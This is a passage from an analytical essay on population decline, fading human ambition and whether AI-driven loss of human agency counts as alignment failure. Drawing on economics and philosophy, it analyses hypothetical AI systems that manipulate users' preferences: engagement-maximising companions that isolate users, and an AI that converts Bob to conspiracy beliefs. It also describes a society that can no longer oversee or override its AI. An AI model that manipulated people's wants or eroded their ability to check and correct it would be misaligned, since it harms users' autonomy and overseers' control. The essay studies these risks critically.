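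The difference between Go players and mathematicians may come partly from how each profession rewards success. Go players win tournaments by beating other people, not AlphaGo. Mathematicians get most of the credit for proving something first, and an AI can prove it before they do. Ambition may therefore survive where people compete with one another, or where they value the activity more than the result.

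The Go figures also leave out anyone who gave up. Lee said after the match that he needed to study Go more, but in 2019 he retired and told the Yonhap news agency that AI was an entity that could not be defeated.

### When institutions no longer need people

Superior machines could also weaken people's position in society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

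1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't function without their work.
3. If AI does the work, that dependence ends, and votes and purchases lose some of their force as well.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
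5. Problems in one system spread to others. For example, a company can use its profits to lobby for laws that increase them.
6. People could eventually lose any real influence over what happens and, in the worst case, the means to survive.

A government that needs educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers has good reason to look after its citizens. It also has to rely on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that runs on AI to oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing citizens much and tend to listen to them less. Most people's influence over what firms produce also depends largely on the wages firms pay them, since about 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour.

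Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, makes people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. That is a serious problem for AI abundance, because most versions of it rely on such payments. This dependence could arise without anyone intending it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because companies and countries that keep people in charge could fall behind those that don't.

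The comparison with oil states is inconclusive. Norway had been a democracy for more than half a century when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Governments also look after pensioners, partly because pensioners vote, even though most no longer work or fight. But pensioners have children and neighbours whose work the state still needs, and every democracy so far has needed its citizens' work.

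The main reply is that aligned AI could represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates, which would argue for each person and keep up with opposing AIs. Ordinary citizens would be better represented than they have ever been, because a delegate could read every proposed law, notice that a clause would cut its owner's income, and organise opposition with millions of other delegates overnight.

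Still, a delegate's bargaining power would depend on its owner's votes, property and legal rights, just as even an excellent lawyer can do little in a court that is free to ignore the law. Delegates would therefore work best if people secured those rights while governments still needed their citizens. It also matters whom the other AI systems serve. An AI police force aligned with a government would reliably carry out that government's intentions and never refuse an order, though a human officer might. One that served the public's interests might refuse, but a government would have to agree to install it.

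Even if AI delegates worked, people could make less effort. Someone whose delegate handled every public question could go years without forming a political opinion, and might then be unable to tell whether the delegate was still serving them well.

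## Whether fewer people or less ambition would matter

For economists, the most important thing a smaller or less ambitious humanity might lose is new ideas. An idea such as the design of a vaccine can benefit any number of people at once, so long-run living standards depend on the total number of ideas people have found. A smaller population would have fewer people looking for new ones.

### A ceiling on knowledge

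The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, worked out where this leads if the population never stops shrinking. In the simplest version of his model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people looking for ideas. If it now grows at a rate *g*, and the number of people falls at a rate η, then after *t* years

growth rate of knowledge = *g* × *e*^(−η*t*)

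Adding up all this growth gives a ceiling:

knowledge in the long run = knowledge today × exp(*g*/η)

If knowledge initially grows at 2 per cent a year (*g*) and the population shrinks at 1 per cent a year (η), knowledge approaches a ceiling of exp(2), or about 7.4, times its present level. Its growth rate falls to 1 per cent a year after about 70 years and to half a per cent after about 140. With a constant population, knowledge would reach the same level in 100 years and keep growing.

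Jones also models a case in which ideas get harder to find, as they have with computer chips. The ceiling then becomes (1 + β*g*/η)^(1/β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Case studies suggest a β of about 3. The table gives both ceilings for several fertility rates, assuming 30 years between generations and knowledge now growing at 2 per cent a year.

| Children per woman | Yearly fall in population | Ceiling, simplest version | Ceiling if ideas get harder to find |
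|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.51% | 49 times today's knowledge | 2.3 times |
| 1.57 | 0.97% | 7.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.4 | 1.35% | 4.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.0 | 2.47% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

In the last column, the fertility rate makes surprisingly little difference. With a constant population, knowledge can grow without limit in either version, but if ideas get harder to find, quadrupling it would take about a thousand years.

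Jones also found that a planner who chose family sizes for the good of each generation would choose a growing population only if they started early enough. If they started too late, there would be so much knowledge and so few people that one more person would add little, so the planner would let the population dwindle.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that lower birth rates have raised output per worker. Deaths in the Second World War suggest how both could be true. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, Acemoglu and his colleagues found that countries that lost more soldiers later had higher incomes per head, while countries that lost more civilians had lower ones. Soldiers' deaths made young workers scarce, which encouraged firms to invest in machines, but civilian deaths mostly made the population smaller. A country with a shrinking population can also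 import ideas from abroad, which isn't possible for the world as a whole.

### When AI does the research

The ceiling disappears if total research effort over all future years is unlimited, and a constant amount of AI research is enough for that. Suppose AI permanently did as much research as a tenth of today's human researchers. In the simplest version, growth in knowledge would fall from 2.2 per cent a year towards 0.2 per cent, so knowledge would eventually double only every 350 years. If ideas get harder to find, AI's research effort has to increase to keep growth steady. With β at 3, increasing that effort by 3 per cent a year would sustain growth of 1 per cent a year.

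AI can already do some of this work. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) describes giving an AI model a problem about the ideal size of a population that takes him an hour or two to solve at a whiteboard. The model solved it in five minutes. Jones already knew how to solve that problem, but in 2026 AI solved problems that nobody had solved before, such as the Navier–Stokes problem.

Mathematics may be unusually easy to automate because a computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs months of trials on patients. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the steps that delay all the others "weak links". Its example is that computers can calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

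If some of those steps always need people, knowledge again has a limit. Suppose AI does nine tenths of research tasks at no cost and people spend all their time on the remaining tenth. Research could then go ten times as fast, but would still slow as the population shrank. If ideas get harder to find and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, knowledge would level off at 3.9 times today's level, compared with 1.9 times without AI.

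In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that need people. These dates are speculative, partly because they asked ChatGPT which tasks past technology had automated. In earlier simulations, Naudé found a growth explosion possible only under unlikely conditions. But research only has to continue as the number of people falls to remove Jones's ceiling, even if growth never explodes.

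### How much the economy needs people

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said in a September 2025 conversation with Rodriguez that he doesn't worry about falling fertility at all. He expects AI to replace people in the labour market in the coming decades, so the economy would never run short of workers. He grants that people who expect AI to disappoint have more reason for concern.

Population decline takes generations and AI is improving by the month, which supports Wiblin's calm about the economy. But he also expects AI to replace people's influence over the world, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, so his reason for calm about the economy is also a reason to worry about politics.

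In *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2024), David Weil argues that steady population decline would do only moderate economic harm, even without AI. He compares populations that have grown or shrunk at a steady rate for long enough that their age mix no longer changes. In a population shrinking by 2 per cent a year, each person could consume 7.5 per cent less than in a constant one, or 14.5 per cent less after allowing for the greater needs of old people. The loss amounts to several years of ordinary growth, although most people would call a 2 per cent decline catastrophic, since it is roughly what one child per woman would produce.

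In Weil's calculations, consumption per person is highest when the population shrinks by about a quarter of a per cent a year, or grows by just under 1 per cent a year if old people need more. Counting the cost of equipping each new worker lowers the best growth rate by about half a percentage point.

The transition to a steady population decline is harder than the steady decline that follows. Weil estimates that by 2050, ageing alone will make South Korea's consumption per person about 30 per cent lower than it would be with its 2020 mix of ages. Raising births now would lower consumption per person further until the 2050s, because the extra children would need support before they could work. However, Weil assumes that only people of working age produce anything. If AI did most of the work, the mix of ages would matter much less.

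Weil also doubts that Jones's ceiling has much to do with the best fertility rate today. The number of educated people will keep rising for decades, and training more scientists is easier than raising a larger population. This could postpone the ceiling for a long time. If the share of people doing research rose twentyfold over 300 years, the number of researchers could stay constant while the population fell by 1 per cent a year. But the share can't exceed 100 per cent, so without AI the ceiling would still apply eventually.

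### Lives that nobody lives

Even if AI did all the work, there might be a reason to want more people, since most of them would enjoy being alive. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as a reason.

On the total view, the best future is the one with the most wellbeing, so a happy life that never happens is a loss. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births fell by 1 per cent a year for ever, only about 13 billion more people would ever be born, as many as would be born in the next hundred years if births stayed constant.

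On the total view, a small population can be as good as a large one if it lasts long enough. A population of 100 million lasting a million years would include as many lives as a population of 10 billion lasting 10,000 years. A small, happy, lasting humanity could therefore be better than a large one that destroyed itself. But if both lasted equally long, the large one would be better unless people in the small one were a hundred times better off. If AI systems could have good lives of their own, those lives would count too, so fewer humans wouldn't necessarily mean fewer good lives.

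Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, on the total view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. He called this conclusion repugnant. People who reject it sometimes judge a future by its average wellbeing instead, which makes a small and very happy humanity better than a large and fairly happy one.

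On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A child who is never conceived is not deprived of anything, so on these views a small population is not objectionable, provided the people in it live well. It is also hard to explain on these views what would be wrong with extinction if everyone freely chose to have no children. The last generation might suffer from a lack of carers and company, but having AI to look after them would weaken that objection.

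In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do, from cancer research to writing history, would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Extinction would therefore harm living people. This argument would not apply if the population shrank but humanity survived, because there would still be people to benefit from this work.

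In *After the Spike* (2025), Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue for stabilising the population. They think it is better for there to be more good lives, and that people also benefit one another. For example, a large population can share one-time costs. If a drug costs a billion dollars to develop, that is $100 per patient if ten million people need it, but $10,000 if only 100,000 do. AI could weaken this argument by making development cheap, though the drug would still need enough patients for a trial.

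Stabilisation is a compromise between these views. Weil calculates that if total wellbeing is the aim, the ideal population is several times the present one in most rich countries, and reaching it would require fertility well above replacement. Spears and Geruso argue that an endless decline is worse than one that stops somewhere, and their argument doesn't require knowing the ideal size.

### People who would welcome decline

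Many environmentalists would be glad to see fewer people. In *Maybe One* (1998), Bill McKibben argued for smaller families because the next fifty years would decide how much damage humanity did to the planet. But that urgency also means falling births would do little to limit climate change, because most emissions cuts have to happen before the population is much smaller. Kuruc (2026) adds that carbon capture needs large fixed investments, which would take a bigger share of a smaller economy's income. But if countries fail to cut emissions per person, a smaller population would make the resulting disaster less severe.

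The environmental case for fewer people is stronger when it concerns other species, which need land that people use. One billion people could leave far more of that land wild, and anyone who values forests and animals for their own sake has a reason to prefer that. AI abundance might undo much of the gain by raising consumption per person. If the population fell by 1 per cent a year while each person's use of land and materials grew by 3 per cent a year, total use would still double in about 35 years.

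Feminist support for population decline starts from what women have gained. Turner (2025), in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, observes that fertility has dropped below replacement in every prosperous society where women are well educated and can get safe, affordable contraception. If births have fallen because women have a choice, the decline is at least partly a sign of success. In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), the feminist theorist Donna Haraway goes further. She urges people to "make kin, not babies" and hopes that humanity will shrink to two or three billion over a couple of centuries. Haraway wants people to care for those they are not related to, including other species, so a smaller humanity would be good if it also became a closer one. A population that shrank because everyone stayed at home with an AI companion would not be what she has in mind.

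### Striving when nobody needs to

Much of the case for ambition disappears once AI can get the same results. Nobody would keep a disease going so that doctors had something to cure. Wiblin says "You don't invent problems in order to have work to do," and that he would have no interest in accomplishing things in a world without serious problems.

However, people invent problems for themselves when they play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball and drop it in the hole, but accepts rules against this because they make golf possible. Suits imagined a utopia where machines met every need, and argued that playing games would be all that was left to do. Someone there could still build a house by hand, but it would be a game, because they could have a better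 one for free. Suits took this as a reason to think games are the best part of life, though his hero, the Grasshopper, fears that people would find their lives worthless if they learned they were only playing.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem from jobs to other activities. People who lose their jobs to AI can still exercise, study and raise children, but these activities would become unnecessary too if a pill kept people fit and a machine taught their children better than they could. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. He thinks much would survive it, including pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake, and goals they set themselves. Other people can also provide a purpose that no machine can take over, as when a woman wants her brother, rather than a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

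By Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard, hobbies alone would not be enough for a good future, however demanding they were. In his 2008 and 2009 essays on what he called fun theory, he argued that people need challenges that keep getting more interesting and that develop their abilities, and that technology should replace dull struggles with better ones instead of removing struggle altogether. He also criticised the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people live in luxury but far more intelligent machines make nearly all the important decisions. He thought the people there had lost their chance to shape the future.

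A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves, would say that striving matters only as a way to feel good, so nothing is lost if people in a less ambitious world enjoy their lives as much as ambitious people do now. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone the feeling of writing a great novel while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in. But when Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, nearly half chose to stay, so some of people's reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life they already have.

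Even a hedonist should hesitate before giving up on effort, because people enjoy getting better at things. Jones expects AI to replace him at the work he most enjoys, inventing models of economic growth, but he thinks he could still find meaning in sitting with friends while AI taught them how the world works. He points out that chess has never been more popular, though a phone can beat the world's best player. People can enjoy all of this without being useful to anyone else. But the satisfaction of having made a real difference to other people would be hard to replace, and some people may care about that more than anything.

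### Smaller, quieter or in danger

Low fertility would take a very long time to end humanity. If the population fell by 1 per cent a year from eight billion, it would take about 440 years to reach 100 million and nearly 1,400 to reach 10,000. The greater risk is that a catastrophe ends humanity sooner. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns that a civilisation that stops advancing may get stuck at a stage when it can destroy itself but can't yet protect itself. If the yearly chance of a fatal catastrophe at that stage were one in a thousand, the risk would be about 10 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

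For survival, losing ambition could matter more than losing people. A few million people who kept working on vaccines and ways to deflect asteroids might be safer than ten billion who didn't. The stakes are larger still on the total view, because people who never settled beyond Earth would give up nearly all the lives that other planets could support. AI might do this work for people who lacked the drive, but somebody would have to want it done. Weil notes that many environmentalists expect a much smaller population to have a better chance of surviving, so even people who care most about survival disagree about the best population size.

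Whether a decline closes off options depends on what later generations could still do. If 100 million people decided to have three children per woman, their population could return to eight billion in about 370 years. They would need enough people who wanted children, their ancestors' knowledge, and control over the machines that supported them. If they had all of these and stayed few because they preferred it, only someone who counts lives never lived or projects never attempted as losses would have much to regret. But if they no longer understood the machines or could not overrule them, they might want to increase their numbers or pursue more ambitious projects but be unable to.

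## Declining agency as alignment failure or legitimate choice

Suppose people come to have few children and seldom attempt anything difficult, but AI looks after them well and nearly all of them say they are happy. AI meant to carry out people's intentions has then done its job. It is less clear whether AI meant to serve their interests has done so, because that depends on how far their interests include agency, the capacity to form one's own aims, act on them and change the outcome.

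### The case for calling it a failure

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI can do what people ask and still fail them by reducing their agency. Most parents would similarly say that a tutor who did a pupil's homework every night had failed, even if the pupil had asked for it. Mitelut and colleagues think human intentions are a poor standard for judging AI, because AI helps to form them. They also point out that people can feel in control without being in control, so they might not notice that they were losing influence over their own lives.

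Their remedy is for AI to protect agency as a separate goal. They define a person's agency by the worthwhile goals still open to that person. Each goal *g* has a value *f*(*g*), which depends both on how much good it would do the person and on whether they could achieve it. Agency is the sum of these values:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

To score an action, the AI works out the value *f*′ that each goal would have afterwards and adds these up with weights:

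*K* = *U*₁*f*′(*g*₁) + *U*₂*f*′(*g*₂) + … + *U*ₖ*f*′(*g*ₖ)

The weight *U* is 1 for a goal that has kept or gained value, and a penalty weight ζ for a goal that has lost value. For each possible action, the AI should then sum *K* over everyone affected, add the approval it expects from the person it is helping, and choose the action with the highest total.

Mitelut and colleagues added the weights to stop a large gain in one goal from making up for the complete loss of others, but the weights don't do this as written. Suppose a woman could start a family, run a business or write music, and each is worth 10 to her. An AI makes writing music worth 40 and the other two worth 0. The two lost goals add 0 to the score whatever ζ is, so the score rises from 30 to 40. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of each loss would work better. If one point were subtracted for every point lost, the score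 would fall to 20.

A simulation by Mitelut and colleagues shows how an honest AI could narrow someone's choices. A person repeatedly picks one of four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random influences affect how much the person values each action, all four stay in use over 10,000 choices. The simulation then adds an AI that is truthful, knows the person's values exactly and has no aims of its own. The AI recommends whichever action it estimates to be best and also raises how much the person values that action, by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. The person ends up choosing one action almost every time.

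The small push has a large effect because it is consistent. After 10,000 random steps of one unit each, someone is typically about 100 units from where they started, because most steps cancel out. Over the same period, pushes of 1/200 of a unit add up to 50, and they go to actions that are already ahead. However, the simulation assumes that AI can influence people's values this way, so it is not evidence that real AI does.

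In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell fears that people will become "lotus eaters" who grow weaker as machines take over the running of civilisation, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so AI that let it happen would go against one of their real preferences. He estimates that humanity has spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. He thinks people did this mostly because they had to, and expects the habit of learning to decay quickly once the need disappears, unless people take steps to keep it.

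A commenter on an online summary of the paper *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* also argued that people value agency, so AI that learned human values properly would protect it. The summary's author replied that human values are flexible, and that AI trying to satisfy many of them at once would erode agency unless its designers gave agency priority.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants faithfully, building bridges for the colonies and spearing anteaters. When a disease kills many of the ants, the humans carry on with their tasks and aren't especially troubled, because nobody asked them to study disease. In another of his stories, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth and don't know that other planets exist.

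Conitzer himself argues that the ants' concepts are too limited for them to give good instructions. His ants never lose any abilities, so the stories support the argument about agency only indirectly. The first story is still a good example of servants who do everything they were asked and let their masters die. The second describes excellent care for creatures that have no say in it.

### The case for leaving people alone

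John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. Someone who spends every evening on the sofa with a film and an AI companion harms nobody. The usual complaint about idle people is that others have to work to support them, and under AI abundance nobody would have to.

The decision to have a child has even stronger protection. In *Children of Choice* (1994), the legal scholar John Robertson argued that people should normally be free to decide whether to have children, because few decisions matter more to the shape and meaning of their lives. At the United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, governments recognised the right of couples and individuals to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. On this view, a low birth rate results from decisions that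 people were entitled to make, and nobody has a duty to society to have a child. A government that treats births as a national target may coerce women, as Romania did when it banned abortion.

Liberals also doubt that anyone is qualified to say which lives are ambitious enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and concluded that a good life for him would centre on that. An AI that steered him towards engineering for his own good, without his consent, would be paternalistic. If all the leading AI systems did this, a few companies would impose their idea of a good life on most of the world.

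Mitelut and colleagues propose a definition of agency that counts only goals that promote well-being, so somebody has to decide which goals those are. They suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the Declaration guarantees both the right to rest and leisure and the right to found a family, and it doesn't require anyone to exercise either right.

Still, most liberals care about more than whether people get what they want. Mill wrote that anyone who lets the world choose their plan of life "has no need of any other faculty than the ape-like one of imitation". Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A liberal can therefore defend a couple who prefer an easy life and still object if AI has left them unable to choose any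 other.

### When AI shapes what people want

Both arguments appeal to what people want, which AI can change. The person in the simulation ended up with one option but collected much more reward than they would have without the AI. They were better off by the values they held at the end.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each later one +100. After three, the total is positive, so an AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction over time will convert him. The paper calls such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by all the sets of preferences the person might come to have.

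They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find a weakness in each:

| Preferences used to judge the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards AI for making people easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Rewards this even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Those the person started with | Can keep people as they were, or push them into a life they come to hate |
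| Those the person would have had without AI | Gives no credit for helping people develop further, and may still allow unwanted influence |
| Those at each moment, provided AI doesn't affect how they develop | Often leaves AI nothing to do |
| Those of the moment, ignoring the future | Still allows some manipulation, such as clickbait |
| One set singled out as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
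| Every set the person might have, each compared with AI doing nothing | Often leaves AI nothing to do |

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call an AI's behaviour unambiguously desirable if the person would like it at least as much as the AI doing nothing, whichever of those preferences they had. The AI may change what people want, but only in ways they would accept under every one of those preferences. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

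The same difficulty affects AI that encourages ambition. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI could push him to become one, but once he is a poet he dislikes the life. If the AI follows his original wish, it will keep urging him on however miserable he becomes.

They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence look good. A story about having children is one example. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that becoming a parent can change what someone cares about so deeply that they can't know beforehand what it will be worth to them. A woman who dreads having a baby at 30 might, at 35, be unable to imagine life without her daughter. She might be equally glad if she had no children. Each future would seem right to her once she was living it, so her later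 satisfaction can't show which one the AI should have encouraged.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers worried about how circumstances shape preferences long before AI could shape them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form when they unknowingly stop wanting what they cannot have. The title refers to a fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster excluded cases where people deliberately train themselves to want less, or where they have tried both options and learned which they prefer.

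Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described Indian women who had put up with violence, hunger or unfair pay partly because they had never thought they were entitled to anything better. Their lack of complaint was poor evidence that they were doing well. She proposed judging societies by what people are able to do and be, using a list of ten central capabilities that includes health, practical reason and play. In her view, the ability matters whether or not people use it. Someone who fasts despite having plenty of food still has a choice that a starving person lacks.

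AI abundance mostly gives people more options, so a preference for an easy life would seldom be a case of sour grapes, in which people persuade themselves that they don't want what they can't have. But some options could disappear. If most single people stayed at home with AI companions, a man who could no longer find anyone to date might decide that he had never wanted a partner. A young mathematician who expected AI to solve every good problem first might lose interest in mathematics in the same way.

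Even then, outsiders should be slow to dismiss what people say they want. Everyone adapts their desires to their circumstances, and most people who give up hope of playing professional football are better off for it. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences formed this way are rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them determines which ones are.

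### Five tests

These arguments suggest five ways of telling a legitimate choice from a failure. One is to check whether an AI or its maker changed people's wants for its own ends. Carroll and colleagues' version of this test doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. Under their definition, a training goal creates an incentive to influence people if every way of doing best at that goal makes people's preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. Keeping people talking for as long as possible is probably such a goal.

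This test misses changes that serve nobody's ends, like the narrowing of choice in the simulation. It also rules out some harmless influence, such as that of a music teacher who changes pupils' tastes partly to earn a living. And once everybody has used AI since childhood, nobody will know how people's preferences would have developed without it.

Another test is reflective endorsement, meaning that people approve of their own wants or way of life after informed thought, free of manipulation. Its advantage is that it lets the people concerned judge for themselves. But a converted Bob may sincerely approve of his new beliefs, and people may feel in charge of decisions that an AI has steered. Researchers could question people after several months without AI, but the few who agreed to give it up would probably not be typical.

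People may also have lost the understanding needed to reflect on their situation. In another of Conitzer's stories, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. The question may have no answer, because a creature that understood physics would be very unlike an ant. People who had never seen humans govern themselves might understand self-government no better than the ants understand physics.

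A test of reversibility avoids some of these problems, because observers need only check whether people can go back, not decide what they ought to want. Mill used this test when he argued that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later freedom. But some legitimate choices are permanent, such as having a child or, after a certain age, having none. The test should therefore be applied to abilities rather than particular decisions, by asking whether people could still form new aims and pursue them.

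A choice that suits each person may lead to a result that nearly everyone dislikes. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found an example among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, the students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Their individual choices made TikTok look valuable, although many would have preferred it not to exist.

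That kind of evidence gives a society a non-paternalistic reason to act, since it would be helping people get what they themselves want. But people rarely all want the same thing. If 70 per cent wished that everyone went out more, the other 30 per cent might be happy at home, and the majority would have no obvious right to their company.

The last test is whether a choice binds people who never made it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an "open future", so adults should not close off important choices before children are old enough to make them. He discussed Amish parents who took their children out of school at about 14. AI could also close off choices if children never learned to read a difficult text or settle a quarrel because an AI always did it for them. But no upbringing keeps every future open. A child who practises the violin for four hours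 a day gives up other things, and every generation inherits languages, laws and debts that it never agreed to.

### Three cases

The table gives rough answers for a contented couple with no children, a population attached to AI companions that companies designed to maximise engagement, and a society that can no longer run its institutions without AI.

| | Couple | Companion users | Dependent society |
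|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI or its maker change their wants for its own ends? | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Would they endorse the result on reflection? | Yes | Many would not | Probably, but they may be unable to judge |
| Can they reverse it? | Not the decision, but they keep their abilities | Yes, but with difficulty | No |
| Would nearly everyone prefer a different joint choice? | Probably not | Quite possibly | Possibly |
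| Does it bind later generations? | Hardly | Partly | Yes |

A couple in their forties talked about having children, spent time with their friends' families and decided against it. Their AI books their travel and does their tax returns. Under the formula that Mitelut and colleagues propose, their agency has fallen, because a goal open to them at 30 is now closed. That seems to be a fault in the formula, since having a child also closes off possibilities. In Nussbaum's terms, the couple had the capability to start a family and chose not to use it. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong needs an argument about people who were never born rather than about how AI treated the couple.

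The man of thirty in the first section, whose AI entertained him every evening, is a harder case. He may also reach his forties without children, but without ever deciding against them. He may say he is content, and perhaps he is. But nobody ever asked him the question the couple answered, so his contentment is weaker evidence that he chose this life.

AI companions are the easiest case to condemn. Suppose a man rates an evening with friends at 2. He would rate each of his first 60 evenings alone with his companion at −1, and each later one at 3. After 100 evenings, the companion's total would be 60 points, compared with 200 for his friends, but after a year it would be 855, compared with 730. A system that maximised his ratings over a year would therefore gain by drawing him away from his friends, although the year would score −365 by his original preferences.

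A company that maximised the time he spent talking would have an even simpler motive, because his friends would compete with it for his evenings. Russell says in the 80,000 Hours interview that recommendation algorithms trained in this way try to "modify you into a more predictable clicker". The man could cancel his subscription in a minute, but by the time he did, his friends might have companions of their own and no longer go out.

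But these companions serve the company at their users' expense, so they are not aligned with their users and are weak evidence about what aligned AI would do. Suppose instead that a charity that gained nothing from longer conversations made a companion, and people loved it so much that just as many stopped looking for partners. This companion would pass the test about the maker's ends. If users knew what they were giving up and still approved, a liberal would have to accept their choice. The remaining objections would concern people who still wanted to go out but found nobody to meet, and children who grew up with a companion before they had made any friends.

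In the dependent society, AI runs the hospitals, courts and power grid, and no living person could take over, though nobody planned this. Suppose that running them without AI would take 2 per cent of adults, each with ten years' training. One engineer can let their knowledge lapse without changing anything, but if they all do, the country will need at least ten years to regain the ability to run these services without AI, and only AI systems will be left to teach it.

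People already depend on technology they couldn't replace. Few city dwellers, for example, could feed themselves without tractors and electricity. But somebody understands each part of that technology and can repair it or shut it down, whereas nobody in this scenario understands the AI well enough to do the same. People who cannot check the AI's work cannot tell whether it still serves them, which also affects whether anyone can call it aligned.

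The best defence of this society is that its members may have accepted the bargain knowingly. Mitelut and colleagues consider a similar objection, which compares the choice to single cells giving up their independence to become part of a body. They reply that it is unclear who could decide this for everyone, and that handing nearly all control to an AI that keeps developing may never be safe. Philip Pettit, whose idea of freedom they borrow, argues that the slave of a kind master is still unfree because the slave depends on the master's continuing kindness.

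If the AI stayed kind for a thousand years, the people in this society might live better than anyone does today, and some would say they had lost nothing of value. But only the first generation could have agreed to the arrangement. Their grandchildren could not leave it, or even find out whether they should. An AI that served their interests would have had reason to prevent this loss of choice, even if it had never refused a request or misled anyone.

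## What a well-aligned AI could do about it

A well-aligned AI could respond to falling births or fading ambition in many ways, from not intervening to forcing people to change. The more it interferes, the stronger its justification has to be, especially since people disagree about whether a smaller or less ambitious humanity would be worse.

### One adviser for hundreds of millions

The least intrusive response is for the AI to stay neutral about whether people have children. It would help one couple plan a nursery and another plan a year at sea. This leaves the decision to the people who have to live with it, and keeps a company's views on population from influencing them.

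But one AI system advises far more people than any doctor or priest, so even a slight bias would matter. Suppose 300 million users could each still have another child (counting one user per couple), and the way the AI talks about children changes each user's chance of having one by one percentage point. That would change the number of births by three million, which is not far short of the number in the United States in a year. No single user would notice, and researchers might not either. If about half of these users would have had the child anyway, detecting the difference would take roughly 40,000 people in each of two groups, and years of waiting.

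Human advisers with biases of the same size have less effect, because their biases partly cancel out. Suppose 300,000 counsellors have 1,000 clients each, and each counsellor, at random, either raises or lowers their clients' chances of having a child by one percentage point. Each would add or remove 10 births, but together they would typically change the total by only about 5,500 (10 × √300,000). Real counsellors' biases cancel less than this because they share a culture, but their opinions don't all come from the same training, as those of copies of one AI model do.

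Neutral behaviour is also hard to define. If the AI never mentions children unless somebody asks, the man of thirty in the first section gets another good film every evening. If it agrees with each user, it can still shift the total without favouring either choice. Suppose 60 per cent of the 300 million lean against having another child, 40 per cent lean towards it, and agreement moves each person's chance of having one by a percentage point in the direction they lean. The net result would be 600,000 fewer births.

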